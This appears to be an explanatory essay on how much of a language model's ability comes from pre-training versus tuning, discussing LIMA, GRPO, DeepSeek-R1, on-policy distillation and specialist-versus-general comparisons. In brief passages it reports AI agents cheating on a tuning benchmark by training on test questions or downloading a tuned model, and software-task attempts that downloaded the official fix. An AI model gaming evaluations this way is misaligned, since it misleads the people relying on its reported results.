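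A Stanford group made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality in its developers' own evaluation, which used GPT-4 as the judge. A widely read memo from inside Google argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this hope in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of this text. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

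The results were very different on tests with known answers. On factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the copies did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes worse. The researchers also made a narrow copy by tuning LLaMA only on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of a test called Natural Questions. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on that test.

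| Score on Natural Questions | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before tuning | 17 | 20 |
| Tuned on broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Tuned on narrow factual questions | 22 | 27 |

The crowd workers missed the difference because the copies imitated ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before tuning and 81% after. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. An answer could look like ChatGPT's and still be completely wrong, and non-experts had little chance of noticing.

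Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the gap came from the base model. More imitation data hardly helped, whereas a larger base model helped on every test. Some of the drop in the table may be an artefact of the scoring, which counts only exact matches, so a conversational answer can fail even if it contains the right name. The researchers also used only supervised fine-tuning and acknowledged that RL might have done better.

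The bottom row of the table shows that fine-tuning can work, although the paper's title has made it look like a case against fine-tuning in general. Tuning on 6,000 cheap examples closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger model and ChatGPT. Tuning for one task is also much closer to what a customer does, since an insurer needs a model that handles claims, not a copy of ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues also expected companies that pre-train powerful models to keep their advantage, while companies that tune an off-the-shelf model on private data might be easier to imitate. The second prediction is less certain, because a competitor can only imitate outputs it can collect, and many business systems are not open to the public.

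### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the same month, May 2023, a team mostly from Meta turned the idea that ability comes from pre-training into a general hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment (making a model behave as its users want) teaches it which format to use with people. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

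"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a model, LIMA, made by tuning the largest LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no RL. The researchers took 750 examples from online forums and how-to articles and wrote or edited the other 250, keeping the tone uniform and the topics varied. People who compared answers to 300 prompts rated LIMA's as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL on human preferences, in 65%. LIMA also beat a LLaMA of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

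Two smaller experiments fit the hypothesis. In one, training a smaller model on up to 16 times as much forum data didn't improve its answers, but training it on more varied questions and better answers did. In the other, adding 30 conversations to the 1,000 single exchanges raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. A model probably couldn't learn to hold a conversation from 30 examples unless it already had most of the ability.

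Later in 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reported that even 1,000 examples were more than necessary. Given a fixed prompt with three good examples, strong base models behaved like assistants and did better in the paper's evaluation than the tuned versions of the same models.

LIMA has a serious weakness, however. Its main evidence is people's preferences between answers, which is the very measure that had misled Gudibande and colleagues. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how badly this can go wrong. They tuned one copy of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems with solutions. On a maths test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84% of the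 time and the maths copy less than 1% of the time. (On questions that require combining several facts, the judge did prefer the better model.)

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes of models tuned on more and more examples. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500 maths problems. Accuracy $P$ grew roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$,

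$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

so each further gain took more data than the last, but the gains didn't stop. All three worked on this at Scale AI, a company that sells training data and so benefits if more examples help. That is a reason to want replications, although the maths scores themselves leave little room for interpretation.

### Does tuning add ability or bring it out?

It is still possible that the maths examples only made existing ability easier to use. The dispute is hard to settle as long as nobody says what "already there" means, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offered a definition. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task if the program may use the model:

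$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program with access to them. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a LoRA add-on, all compressed. Its length in bits measures how much information the adaptation adds, so prompting and tuning can be compared on the same scale. If a short program reaches the target score, most of the information must already have been in the model.

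On the same maths test, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 characters of plain text, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model's score from under 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For the 7-billion-weight version, the best program reached 1.1% when the weights were random and 67.6% after pre-training, though the second result took about 5 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

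On this account, pre-training makes a good score possible and post-training makes it easy to get. That is plausible, but post-training also raised the best score in the experiments. For SmolLM3, another small open model, the best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Some of that gain may come from the test's training problems, which were in both models' post-training data.

The definition also leaves out computation, since it counts only information. A few lines of code can start an RL run that lasts for weeks, and whatever the model learns from it would count as almost no added information. A short program therefore doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

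*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts as superficial only what a model gains from retraining its last layer, and by that standard maths needs more than superficial tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a model may hold useful knowledge that retraining the last layer can't reach. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes the sensible point that no method always elicits existing capabilities or always creates new ones. Good demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced, and RL can merely amplify what it already does.

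There is good evidence for a weak version of the hypothesis, that pre-training supplies most of what a model knows and a little tuning is enough to change how it answers. The strict version, that a small set of examples is enough to bring out everything a model can do, is wrong for maths and probably for other reasoning tasks.

### Two claims that people run together

ChatGPT popularised the beliefs that the developer's post-training matters a great deal and that customers no longer gain anything by tuning a model themselves. The InstructGPT experiments strongly support the first belief. None of these experiments tested the second, though people often treat it as a consequence of the first. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with a GPT-3 tuned for one customer's task. The narrow copy of ChatGPT and the maths-tuned Llama both improved a lot on the tasks they were tuned for.

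The superficial alignment hypothesis does not support the second belief either. If tuning teaches only format, a company should be able to teach a model its own report format with a few hundred examples. If tuning can also add ability, a company with suitable data can do that too.

A better argument against customer tuning is that the developer may have already tuned the model on the same tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues ran their experiments on base models because they expected the finished versions to have already been tuned extensively on the tasks they were testing. A customer who starts from a finished model has less to gain from further tuning on school maths, or on anything else the developer has covered. How much the customer can gain on their own tasks depends on what went into the developer's post-training, which has grown greatly since InstructGPT.

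## How much of a general-purpose model is itself the product of tuning?

Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3. Today the leading companies seem to use several times as much computation for post-training as for pre-training. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm that follows the AI chip industry, estimates that pre-training's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5% to 55%. Lambert reproduces the firm's chart, in which the later quarters are projections.

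### Where the computation goes

Pre-training may have grown even as its share shrank, because the total has grown so fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the two companies' combined capacity grew by that factor over the period of the chart, pre-training would have nearly doubled, from 0.67 units to 1.19 (0.07 × 17), and post-training would have grown about 190-fold, from 0.05 units to 9.35.

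The exact percentages deserve little weight. SemiAnalysis's figures for the two kinds of training leave 28% of computing power at the start and 38% at the end for everything else, including answering users, while Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used about half its computing power for answering users in 2025. But separate evidence supports the general direction. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI argues that OpenAI prioritized post-training for GPT-5 because additional computation brought better returns there. OpenAI couldn't yet scale post-training to the level of GPT-4.5's whole training run, so GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5.

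Pre-training still works. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) discusses OpenAI's published measurements of how well its base models predict code they haven't seen. The measurements cover models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an internal model, and he reads them as confirmation that base models are still improving.

Post-training has become expensive largely because RL makes the model do long pieces of work. Lambert gives figures from one day of a Microsoft training run with a million attempts. The median attempt took 7 minutes for a maths or science problem, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. Grading by other language models adds to the cost, and so do the tasks themselves. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, Xu's (许) Chinese report on a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, puts the leading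 developers' data budgets for 2026 at more than $10 billion and the price of a single high-quality software engineering task at more than $10,000.

The share of computation used for tuning is a poor guide to how much of a model's ability comes from it. In pre-training, the model is corrected on every token of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it may work for an hour and a half and receive only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit of information. RL can therefore use most of the computation while contributing a small part of what the model knows.

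### DeepSeek-R1 and answers a program can check

OpenAI showed in September 2024 that its o1 model's accuracy on competition maths kept rising with more RL, but the company didn't publish its method. In January 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method behind their own reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1*. According to Interconnects, large-scale RL then became the centrepiece of post-training.

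DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. For each maths problem, the model wrote a group of solutions, and a program compared the final answers with the known one. The program also checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the right places. If $r_i$ is the score of solution $i$, then the training signal for that solution is

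$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of solutions in the group. Training makes every token in a solution more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, with limits on how far the model can move in one step.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its signal would be +2.65, so rare successes on hard problems count for more. The method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Earlier methods used a second network to estimate the model's expected score on a problem, whereas GRPO uses the group's average.

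R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions also became much longer, and it began to go back and check its own steps, although nobody had shown it how. But it was unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the model it released, DeepSeek used R1-Zero as a source of data and went through these stages:

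1. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable worked solutions, which gave RL a better starting point.
2. RL on problems with checkable answers.
3. Another round of supervised fine-tuning. The model from stage 2 wrote many solutions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 good ones and added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing.
4. A final round of RL, on both reasoning problems and ordinary requests.

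DeepSeek said all this took about 147,000 hours of GPU time, compared with about 2.8 million for the model it started from. The recipe that made RL central therefore added only about 5% to the GPU time. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, spending has grown enormously since then.

DeepSeek also used the examples from stage 3 to tune smaller models made by other companies. A base model with 32 billion weights reached 72.6% on AIME 2024 after this distillation, but only 47.0% when the team applied large-scale RL to it directly. For a small model, copying a stronger model's worked solutions took less compute and gave better results than finding solutions by trial and error.

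The steps that produced InstructGPT have largely disappeared from these recipes. As Lambert tells Interconnects, developers now use few human-written demonstrations, and reward models trained on human preferences are no longer the main target of RL. Timbers adds that nearly all leading developers have also dropped direct preference optimisation.

### Many specialists merged into one model

RL on a mixture of subjects has a drawback. When a developer trains one model on maths, code and tool use in the same run, improvements in one eventually come at the expense of another. Several developers now train separate specialists instead, as the K2 Team did, and combine them afterwards. The commonest way of combining them is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Interconnects traces it to MiMo-V2-Flash, which the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released in January 2026, and describes three steps:

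1. The developer trains a separate specialist, or teacher, for each domain, usually with supervised fine-tuning followed by RL.
2. A single general model, the student, writes its own answers to prompts from all the domains.
3. For each token the student has written, the relevant teacher computes how probable it would have found that token, and training moves the student towards the teacher.

The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

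$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{d(x)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the student's own answer, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_{d(x)}$ the teacher for the domain that $x$ belongs to. For each token in the answer, the loss adds the log of the ratio between the student's probability and the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher 5%, the token adds log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the loss, and training makes the student less likely to write it. If the student gave it 20% and the teacher 80%, it adds log 0.25 ≈ −1.4, and training makes it more likely. The average of this sum over the student's answers is called the reverse KL divergence, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

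"On-policy" means that the student trains on text it generates itself. In ordinary distillation, the student trains on the teacher's finished answers, so it rarely gets examples of how to continue after its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token the student generates, including those that follow a mistake. The student also gets far more feedback than in RL. A 10,000-token solution produces 10,000 comparisons with the teacher, whereas GRPO would give all the tokens the same signal. However, the method needs a good teacher, which somebody has to train by other means.

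Xiaomi used about six teachers. DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, used more than ten, as did Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, which repeated the whole process with refreshed teachers. Lambert lists the latest GPT models among those using the method. Some developers use other methods. Microsoft combined three RL-trained specialists into MAI-Thinking-1 through supervised fine-tuning on their outputs, then gave the model another round of RL. The Chinese model GLM-5 went through RL first for reasoning, then for acting with tools, and then for general use.

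Part of the appeal is that separate teams can each work on one specialist at the same time, using methods they already understand. Lambert and Timbers, who worked on the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, think their recipe stayed simple partly because the institute couldn't coordinate anything more complicated.

All this makes it hard to contrast general-purpose models with task-specific tuning. Models made this way get much of their skill at maths and coding from specialist models that the developer tuned for those tasks. Customers see one model because the developer merges the specialists before selling it.

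### Does RL add ability?

It is less clear with RL than with supervised fine-tuning whether tuning adds ability or brings out what was already there, because in RL the model learns only from its own attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that the base model could already solve nearly everything its RL-tuned version could.

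They compared the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each on 2% of attempts. RL raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts per problem, the tuned model averages only 50%, while the base model reaches 99%.

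Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in maths, programming and problems involving images. The RL-tuned models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. In one comparison on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts, both models solved 19 of the 30 problems, only the base model solved another four, and neither solved the remaining seven, so the RL-tuned model solved nothing that the base model couldn't. The researchers concluded that RL makes a model take good reasoning paths more often but abandon others that would sometimes have worked. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, let a model solve new problems.

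One objection is that with enough attempts a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems, and found at least one valid solution for most of them. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where it is much harder to pass the tests by guessing. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) were not convinced. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they counted an attempt as correct only if another language model judged both the reasoning and the answer to be correct. On AIME, the RL-tuned model then stayed ahead even with many attempts. This result depends on how well the judging model detects bad reasoning.

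A different reply is that the RL runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as maths and code. The tuned model solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The improvement was largest where the original model had been weakest. But the original model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a base model. *ProRL* is good evidence that long RL can add ability to a model, but weaker evidence about what RL can do for a model that has only been pre-trained.

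Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) suggested a way to reconcile these findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. RL increased the number of problems a model could solve in 128 attempts, but only when the training problems were a little beyond what pre-training had covered. It added nothing on problems the model had already mastered, and it failed on problems so hard that no attempt succeeded. Yue and colleagues may have tested models mostly on problems they had already mastered, since pre-training text contains a lot of school and competition maths.

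By 2026, part of the argument had shifted to how to define "adding ability", as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did. For most uses the dispute matters less than it seems to, because someone who asks a legal question wants one answer and has no program to pick the correct one out of 256. For that person, a model that goes from being right 2% of the time to 90% has gained an ability. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it finishes without a mistake on 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it does so on 61%. RL would therefore make a useless agent useful even if it only made the model more reliable at things it could already do.

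The dispute matters more to anyone planning a training run, because if RL works only on problems the model sometimes solves, the starting model limits what the run can achieve.

### The same tuning for different base models

Giving several base models identical tuning can show how much the starting model matters. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *No Second Run* while developing a model called 801 at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the company Xinxu AI. They tuned 801 and five other open base models of 26 to 35 billion weights on the same 6.3 billion tokens, nearly all maths, science and code, without RL.

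| Base model | Average before tuning | Average after the same tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 | 76.7 | 83.8 |
| 801 | 73.1 | 81.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 73.1 | 79.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 68.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3 | 66.2 | 78.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 55.7 | 63.5 |

The order didn't change, although the gap between the first and fifth models shrank from 10.5 points to 5.5. The columns average different sets of 13 tests, so they can't show how much any model improved. A few tests appear in both, including MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. On that test, Qwen3 rose from 45% to 77% and Qwen3.5 from 67% to 82%. Format probably accounts for much of Qwen3's low initial score.

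Tuning did far less to even out the models' factual knowledge. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, 801 scored 34.5% after tuning and the other five scored between 7% and 12%. All six had seen the same tuning data, so the difference must come from pre-training. Scores also differed widely on questions about long documents, where 801 scored 61% after tuning and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 18.5%, although their averages before tuning were almost identical.

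Some base models also learn faster than others. Cai and colleagues describe a model's score after $N$ steps of tuning as

$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0},$$

where $N_0$ is the step at which they first tested it, $b$ the score at that point, and $k$ the number of points gained each time the amount of tuning grows tenfold. On a test of calling software tools, 801 started at 31.3 and Qwen3 at 40.0. But 801 gained 8.6 points per tenfold increase and Qwen3 only 3.3, so 801 was ahead from step 697 on. On SWE-bench Pro, which asks a model to fix problems in real software projects, Qwen3 scored zero for the first 120 steps and reached 8.8% by step 1,922. At that step 801 scored 43.4%. An RL run on these tasks that began from the early Qwen3 versions would have had almost no successes to reinforce.

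A base model's test scores don't reliably reveal this potential. During one stretch of 801's pre-training, from 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens, its average score stayed near 61. But when the team tuned copies saved during that stretch, later copies scored higher, rising from 65.3 to 66.8. The copy that scored best before tuning ranked third afterward, and the one that had ranked sixth came first. The team tuned each copy only once, so small differences may be chance. A developer who looked only at the untuned scores might have stopped pre-training too early.

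801's pre-training included a lot of what developers used to keep for post-training, so these results may overstate the importance of pre-training. Its designers had language models work on 220,000 tasks taken from real software projects. They screened the attempts, in part for cheating such as downloading the official fix, and kept 1.1 million of them, totaling more than 100 billion tokens. They used this text as part of the final stage of pre-training. DeepSeek also selected good attempts by a model and trained on them in the third stage of R1, where this counted as tuning.

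That probably explains much of 801's success as an agent. After the light tuning described above, it averaged 58.4 on four tests of programming and computer security. The best of the fully post-trained models in the comparison, a coding specialist called Flint, averaged 50.2. Most of the lead comes from one test, writing fast code for graphics chips, and without it Flint would be ahead by 53.2 to 52.0. Even so, 801 came remarkably close for a model with so little post-training. But the result doesn't show that pre-training beats tuning, because 801 had already been trained on a million worked examples of the same kind of task.

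Another weakness of the comparison is that the team that made 801 also chose the tuning data and used them to guide 801's pre-training. Other data might have suited another model better.

### The same base models with different tuning

*PostTrainBench* (2026) ran the reverse experiment, keeping the base models fixed and varying who tuned them. It gave AI agents four small base models, with about 2 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests covering maths, science, code, tool use, medical questions and open-ended requests. For each pairing of model and test, an agent had ten hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, to raise the model's score. The agent could search the web, collect data and choose any training method, but it could not train on the test questions or substitute a different model.

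The base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions tuned by their own developers averaged 51.1%. The best agent raised the base models' average to 23.2%, closing about 36% of that gap. On this measure, tuning accounts for most of a tuned model's score, and human teams were much better at it than the agents of early 2026, such as Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

This doesn't mean that 85% of the finished models' ability came from tuning. The experiments on the superficial alignment hypothesis suggest that a few examples would have recovered some of the missing points. The developers also had far more than the agents' ten hours on one chip. But they had to make one model that did well on everything, while each agent only had to do well on one test.

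That narrower goal sometimes gave the agents an advantage. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding model, tuned Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights to score 89% on the test of tool use, where Google's own tuned version scored 67%. The agent trained the model for that one task in ten hours, while Google had far greater resources for its tuning. This result is closer to a customer's situation than the averages are. Some other agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading an already tuned model.

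## When does a tuned model beat the best general model, and for how long?

A customer who could tune a small model can usually buy a much larger general-purpose one instead. Between 2023 and early 2025, the general model won three well-known comparisons. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on financial text and Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions, and OpenAI's own programming-contest system lost to the company's next general model. These results did much to turn opinion against specialised models, but the comparisons support a weaker conclusion because of how they were designed. BloombergGPT was not a tuned model, for example, and the prompts given to GPT-4 in the medical comparison drew on the same exam questions that Google had used to tune Med-PaLM 2.

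### BloombergGPT against GPT-4

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced a language model with 50 billion weights. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, reasoned that a general model would serve many of the company's tasks, but that most of its applications were financial and needed something more specific. So they pre-trained a model from scratch, using a collection of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Although Bloomberg had been collecting financial documents for forty years, web pages made up 82% of the financial tokens, and Bloomberg's own articles little more than 1%. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes an open alternative, estimates that the training took 650,000 GPU hours and cost $2.67 million.

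BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than the open general models Bloomberg compared it with, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on eight financial datasets and compared its results with Bloomberg's published scores and those of small models that other researchers had trained for each task. Most of the scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.

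| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment of sentences from financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment in financial news and microblogs (FiQA) | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying relations in company filings | – | 47 | 56 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial tables | 43 | 76 | 61 |

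The comparison between the first two columns is reasonably fair, since GPT-4 had as many examples in its prompt as BloombergGPT. GPT-4 scored higher on four of the five tasks that both attempted. But Bloomberg had pre-trained a new model rather than tuning a strong general one, whereas GPT-4 came with all of OpenAI's post-training, and Li and colleagues suspected that it was also larger. The result is good evidence that a company with a few million dollars shouldn't try to compete with OpenAI at pre-training, but we can learn very little about tuning from it.

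The last column shows that models a tiny fraction of GPT-4's size beat it at sorting headlines, finding names and identifying relations. They roughly matched it on sentiment and did much worse on questions that required calculation. Their success depended heavily on having the right training data. The model that scored 83 at finding names had been trained on financial agreements much like those in the test, while the same kind of model trained on a general dataset scored 17.

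### Med-PaLM 2 against better prompts

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's general model PaLM 2 tuned mostly on medical exam questions. These included 10,178 training questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On the 1,273 MedQA test questions, Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5%, a record, while GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt.

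In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights. Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers every training question and writes out its reasoning. The software keeps the reasoning only if the answer is correct.
2. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and places them in the prompt, together with GPT-4's reasoning.
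3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

The written reasoning contributed about 3.4 points, and the choice of examples and the voting about 2.2 each. GPT-4's own explanations worked better as examples than those clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (86.9% against 83.8%, without voting). Medprompt needed five calls to the model per question, while Google's most elaborate procedure needed 44. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of the questions until the end to check that they hadn't fitted the method to the test, and GPT-4 did just as well on those questions.

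Medprompt needs the MedQA training questions and their answers, the same material that Google used for tuning, so this result doesn't prove that specialised data are unnecessary, though people often cite it as proof. The study compared two ways of using labelled questions, each with a different general model underneath. A hospital without thousands of graded questions could not have copied either method. Nobody tuned GPT-4 on the questions, so the study doesn't show whether tuning would have added anything to Medprompt, though Nori and colleagues thought the two might complement each other. A follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), still counts medicine among the fields where a general model needs adaptation before it is useful in practice.

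Both teams also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Google built Med-PaLM 2, while the Medprompt team came mostly from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and included one OpenAI employee. The comparison covered only multiple-choice questions. Google had also tested Med-PaLM 2's written answers to 1,066 consumer questions, and physicians preferred them to other physicians' answers on eight of nine criteria, but Medprompt was not tested this way.

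### A contest specialist against its successor

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest with six hard problems, each divided into subtasks. OpenAI entered a specialised system in 2024 and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The company trained its reasoning model o1 further, using reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, to produce o1-ioi. Software built around o1-ioi collected 10,000 of the model's solutions per subtask, ran them on computer-generated inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups with a scoring formula and submitted up to 50 solutions per problem, the limit for human contestants.

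The system scored 213 points, about average among the contestants. OpenAI later ran its next general model, o3, on the same problems with the same submission limit. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It made only 1,024 attempts per problem, and the selection rule was simply to submit the 50 solutions that had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow but obviously correct program and comparing its output with that of the fast one.

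Ratings on Codeforces, a contest website, show which parts of the specialisation had helped:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---:|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, the tuned model alone | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting solutions that fail the public tests | 2,092 |
| o1-ioi with all its selection software | 2,214 |
| o3 | 2,724 |

The extra tuning added 134 points and the selection software added 407. So o3 mainly made hand-built software obsolete, the kind of engineering Sutton warns about in his essay. OpenAI had also tuned o3, using far more computation for reinforcement learning than it had for o1. The comparison was therefore between an older model with some extra tuning for contests and a newer one with much more tuning overall. OpenAI ran both systems itself, and nobody reported how much the same contest training would have added to o3.

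The tuned model's lead was brief in any case. The contest took place in September 2024. On 20 December, according to *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI invited outside testers to apply for access to o3.

### Narrow tasks with a fixed set of answers

Small models beat GPT-4 on headlines and names in 2023. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) tested newer small models on relation extraction, which means finding how two named things in a text are related. In their version of the task, the model receives a sentence with two names marked and must choose a label from a list. For "Curie was born in Warsaw", the label might be "place of birth". They used LoRA to tune five open models with 360 million to 3 billion weights on a single consumer graphics card, and compared them with two general models on seven public datasets of news, web and encyclopedia text.

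The F1 score here is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the relations a model reports that are correct and $R$ is the share of the real relations that it finds. A model that reports 80 relations, of which 60 are correct, when the text contains 100, has $P = 0.75$, $R = 0.60$ and an F1 of 0.67.

| Model | Weights | Examples in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2, tuned | 3 billion | 2 | 0.844 |
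| Qwen2.5, tuned | 0.5 billion | 2 | 0.828 |
| RoBERTa, tuned separately for each dataset | 0.125 billion | – | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.2, tuned | 3 billion | 0 | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4 | not published | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not published | 0 | 0.662 |

The last three rows are the fairest comparison, because those models received the same kind of prompt, with the permitted labels and no examples. The tuned Llama won on all seven datasets, but the conditions favoured it. It was trained on data from the same seven datasets as the test questions. The general models saw only the names of the labels, and an answer counted only if it matched the expected label exactly. GPT-5.4 also ran at its default setting, which does no reasoning before the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the two general models tested here.

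The comparison doesn't include a general model with good examples in its prompt, chosen as in Medprompt. In the 2023 financial study, 20 examples raised GPT-4's score for finding names from 36 to 57, still below the small specialised model's 83. A similar gain here would more than close the 13-point gap, though it's hard to know whether a newer model on a different task would gain as much.

Tuning probably helps so much here because the labels follow conventions. Someone had to decide whether a company's founder also counts as its employee, and even a very capable model can't infer that decision from the label's name without seeing examples or reading the rule. The results fit this explanation. RoBERTa, a 2019 design that can't hold a conversation, did about as well as tuned models 24 times its size. Making Qwen2.5 six times larger didn't improve its results on these datasets when the training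 data covered only those datasets. An extra round of pre-training on novels barely changed Llama's scores on literary texts, but labelled examples made a large difference.

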